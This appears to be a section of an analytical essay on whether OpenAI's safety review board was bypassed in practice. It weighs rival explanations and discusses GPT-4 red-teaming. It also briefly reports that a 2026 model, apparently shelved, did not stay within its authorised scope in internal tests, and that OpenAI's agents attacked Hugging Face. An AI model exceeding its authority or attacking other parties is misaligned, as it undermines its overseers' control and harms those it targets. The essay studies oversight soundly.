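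Vaughan's findings also suggest a danger that a search for skipped reviews would miss. Reviewers might approve a model, then a slightly stronger one because it differs so little from the last, and then another, without anyone comparing the tenth model with the first. Every review would have taken place, so this would be closer to Bromley and Powell's means–ends decoupling. The complaints about GPT-4o and shrinking test times are mostly of this kind. They are better evidence for means–ends decoupling than the India test is for policy–practice decoupling, though OpenAI's plan to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o is evidence against both.

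### Rival explanations

A company can miss or nearly miss a review for reasons other than decoupling. If formal review is decoupled from practice, staff would be expected to skip reviews even when everyone agrees the rule applies, and to keep doing so under different managers and after the rule is worded more clearly. Four rival explanations lead to different predictions.

If an unclear rule caused the disputes, they should cluster in borderline cases, and cautious staff should sometimes have sent the DSB models that didn't need a review. The known disputes do cluster in borderline cases, involving a limited trial, a set of features and a cheaper revision. Nobody is reported to have alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 without the DSB's approval, the release that most obviously needed it. No evidence has emerged on whether there were unnecessary reviews, though the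 DSB's files would show any that took place.

If people were still learning a new process, lapses would occur early on and then become less frequent, whoever was in charge. The India test fits this well. The DSB's processes dated from 2021, but if GPT-4 was the first eligible model, the panel had nothing it was obliged to review for a year or more. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it was continuing "to learn from, and refine" the process. Toner's remark under oath that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" is better evidence, because companies can be expected to write the sort of thing Microsoft did. By the time of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, about a year after the India test, the process worked well enough that Murati caught the problem before it became a bypass.

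If Microsoft was responsible for the breach, the missed reviews should be for Microsoft's releases rather than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's files should contain objections. This explanation fits the India test best, especially if OpenAI advised against the test, as Madhyamam reports, but it doesn't account for the features or GPT-4 Turbo. Robertson and colleagues noticed that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses at the trial some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?" That question suited most of the events in the case, but not the India test, because Microsoft was involved in it.

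If one executive was deliberately evading review, false statements about reviews should trace back to him and all err in a convenient direction, and reviews should go normally when he is not involved. He would probably also do similar things on subjects unrelated to safety reviews. Two of the three disputes do trace back to Altman. Khaleej Times reported Murati's complaint that he told different people opposite things, which she did not limit to safety. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, describes a much earlier case from the negotiations over Microsoft's investment. Dario Amodei found a clause that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger, which undercut a safety commitment he cared about. Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

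If Altman did deliberately invent a legal exemption, the review rule must have had force among the people around him. He must have thought that Murati would otherwise insist on a review, and she did insist. In a company where formal review was fully decoupled from practice, nobody would need an excuse to skip one. A product manager would just launch, and the panel would hear about it later or not at all.

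The two explanations can merge over time, however. McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty, Piedmont Exedra reported. If enough managers learn from the chief executive to claim approvals they haven't obtained, one man's evasion becomes the company's practice. But McCauley was relaying what others had told the board, and no reported example involves anyone other than Altman misstating a DSB decision.

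A combination of causes seems most likely. A vague rule that nobody had used before explains how all three disputes could arise. Microsoft's independence explains why OpenAI did not prevent the one in India, and Altman's alleged statements explain why the other two became serious. Decoupling could also explain all three, but it would also lead to missed reviews in clear cases, and nobody has publicly described one after several years of lawsuits, leaks and investigative journalism.

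### Releases that testing delayed or changed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it to the public in March 2023. Outside experts spent part of the time in between trying to get dangerous help from it. One of them was Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who studies how AI could affect the risk of unintentional conflict. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), she tested it directly for about ten hours, mostly using a "non-safety" version to find the upper limit of the model's knowledge.

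Testing of this kind seems to have affected the product. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the model gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities without safety mitigations, and OpenAI released a version with mitigations to the public. Outsiders could also examine and criticise the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* discussed the work's limitations and compared it with the US government's guidance on managing AI risks.

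OpenAI held back the best model in the industry for seven months, which is real evidence against a separation between formal review and practice. A company that wanted only the appearance of a review could have run a few tests and launched in the autumn. Some of the delay was probably ordinary product work, and one of the testers thought poorly of the project, but it is hard to believe that the delay was purely for show.

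Testing a model is separate from submitting it to the DSB, and the India test took place during those same months. Some of Microsoft's users already had the model while Kahn and others were looking for dangers. The test results also didn't always reach the people who were supposed to oversee the company. The red-team member who spoke to Cognitive Revolution found that the nonprofit board hadn't tried GPT-4 and didn't know how easily users could get round its safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have taken testing quite seriously while being rather casual about oversight.

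The clearest case of a stopped release is much more recent. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a flagship release while its rivals were launching theirs, which a purely ceremonial review would not have led it to do.

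### Inferring the past from later conduct

The Astra decision is very weak evidence about whether the older charges against OpenAI are true. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Congress was investigating, so the company had strong reason to be careful. It would probably have shelved a model that exceeded its authority whether or not it had ignored the DSB four years earlier.

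The rules had changed too. Good conduct under the safety plan that The Star reported in December 2023 is not evidence of good conduct before it, and might even suggest that the old arrangement needed fixing. Later bad conduct is not evidence of earlier bad conduct either. Frenkel and colleagues reported that executives told worried employees in 2026 that tests had to go ahead on schedule, but those executives were working under new rules and different commercial pressures, and may not have been the same people.

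How much we can learn from OpenAI's later conduct depends on which explanation is right. If the trouble in 2022 and 2023 was Altman's honesty, his later statements about reviews are relevant evidence, because he is still chief executive. If the trouble was an unfamiliar rule, later improvement is expected and doesn't show whether the company learned something or had nothing to learn. Only the decoupling theory predicts that the problem will persist through changes of rules and staff, so it would be weakened by a long run of reviews that visibly constrained OpenAI, of which one shelved model is the beginning.

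Critics see the separation persisting in OpenAI's governance. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign scorecard published a year after the attorneys general agreed to the restructuring, judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are not on the for-profit board, and OpenAI appointed the second, Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline. But meeting the minimum requirements is still compliance, and the board's membership in 2026 is not evidence that anyone skipped a review in 2022.

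OpenAI's later descriptions of its own past need checking as well. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages over most of a year. It did this before the DSB existed, which shows that it could delay a release on safety grounds without one. In a March 2025 post on safety, OpenAI portrayed this caution as excessive for a model of that strength. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research, praised most of the post but objected that it rewrote GPT-2's history "in a concerning way". Since OpenAI and its former head of policy research disagree even about a release that took place in public, the company's recollections of what an internal panel did in 2022 are a poor substitute for the panel's records.
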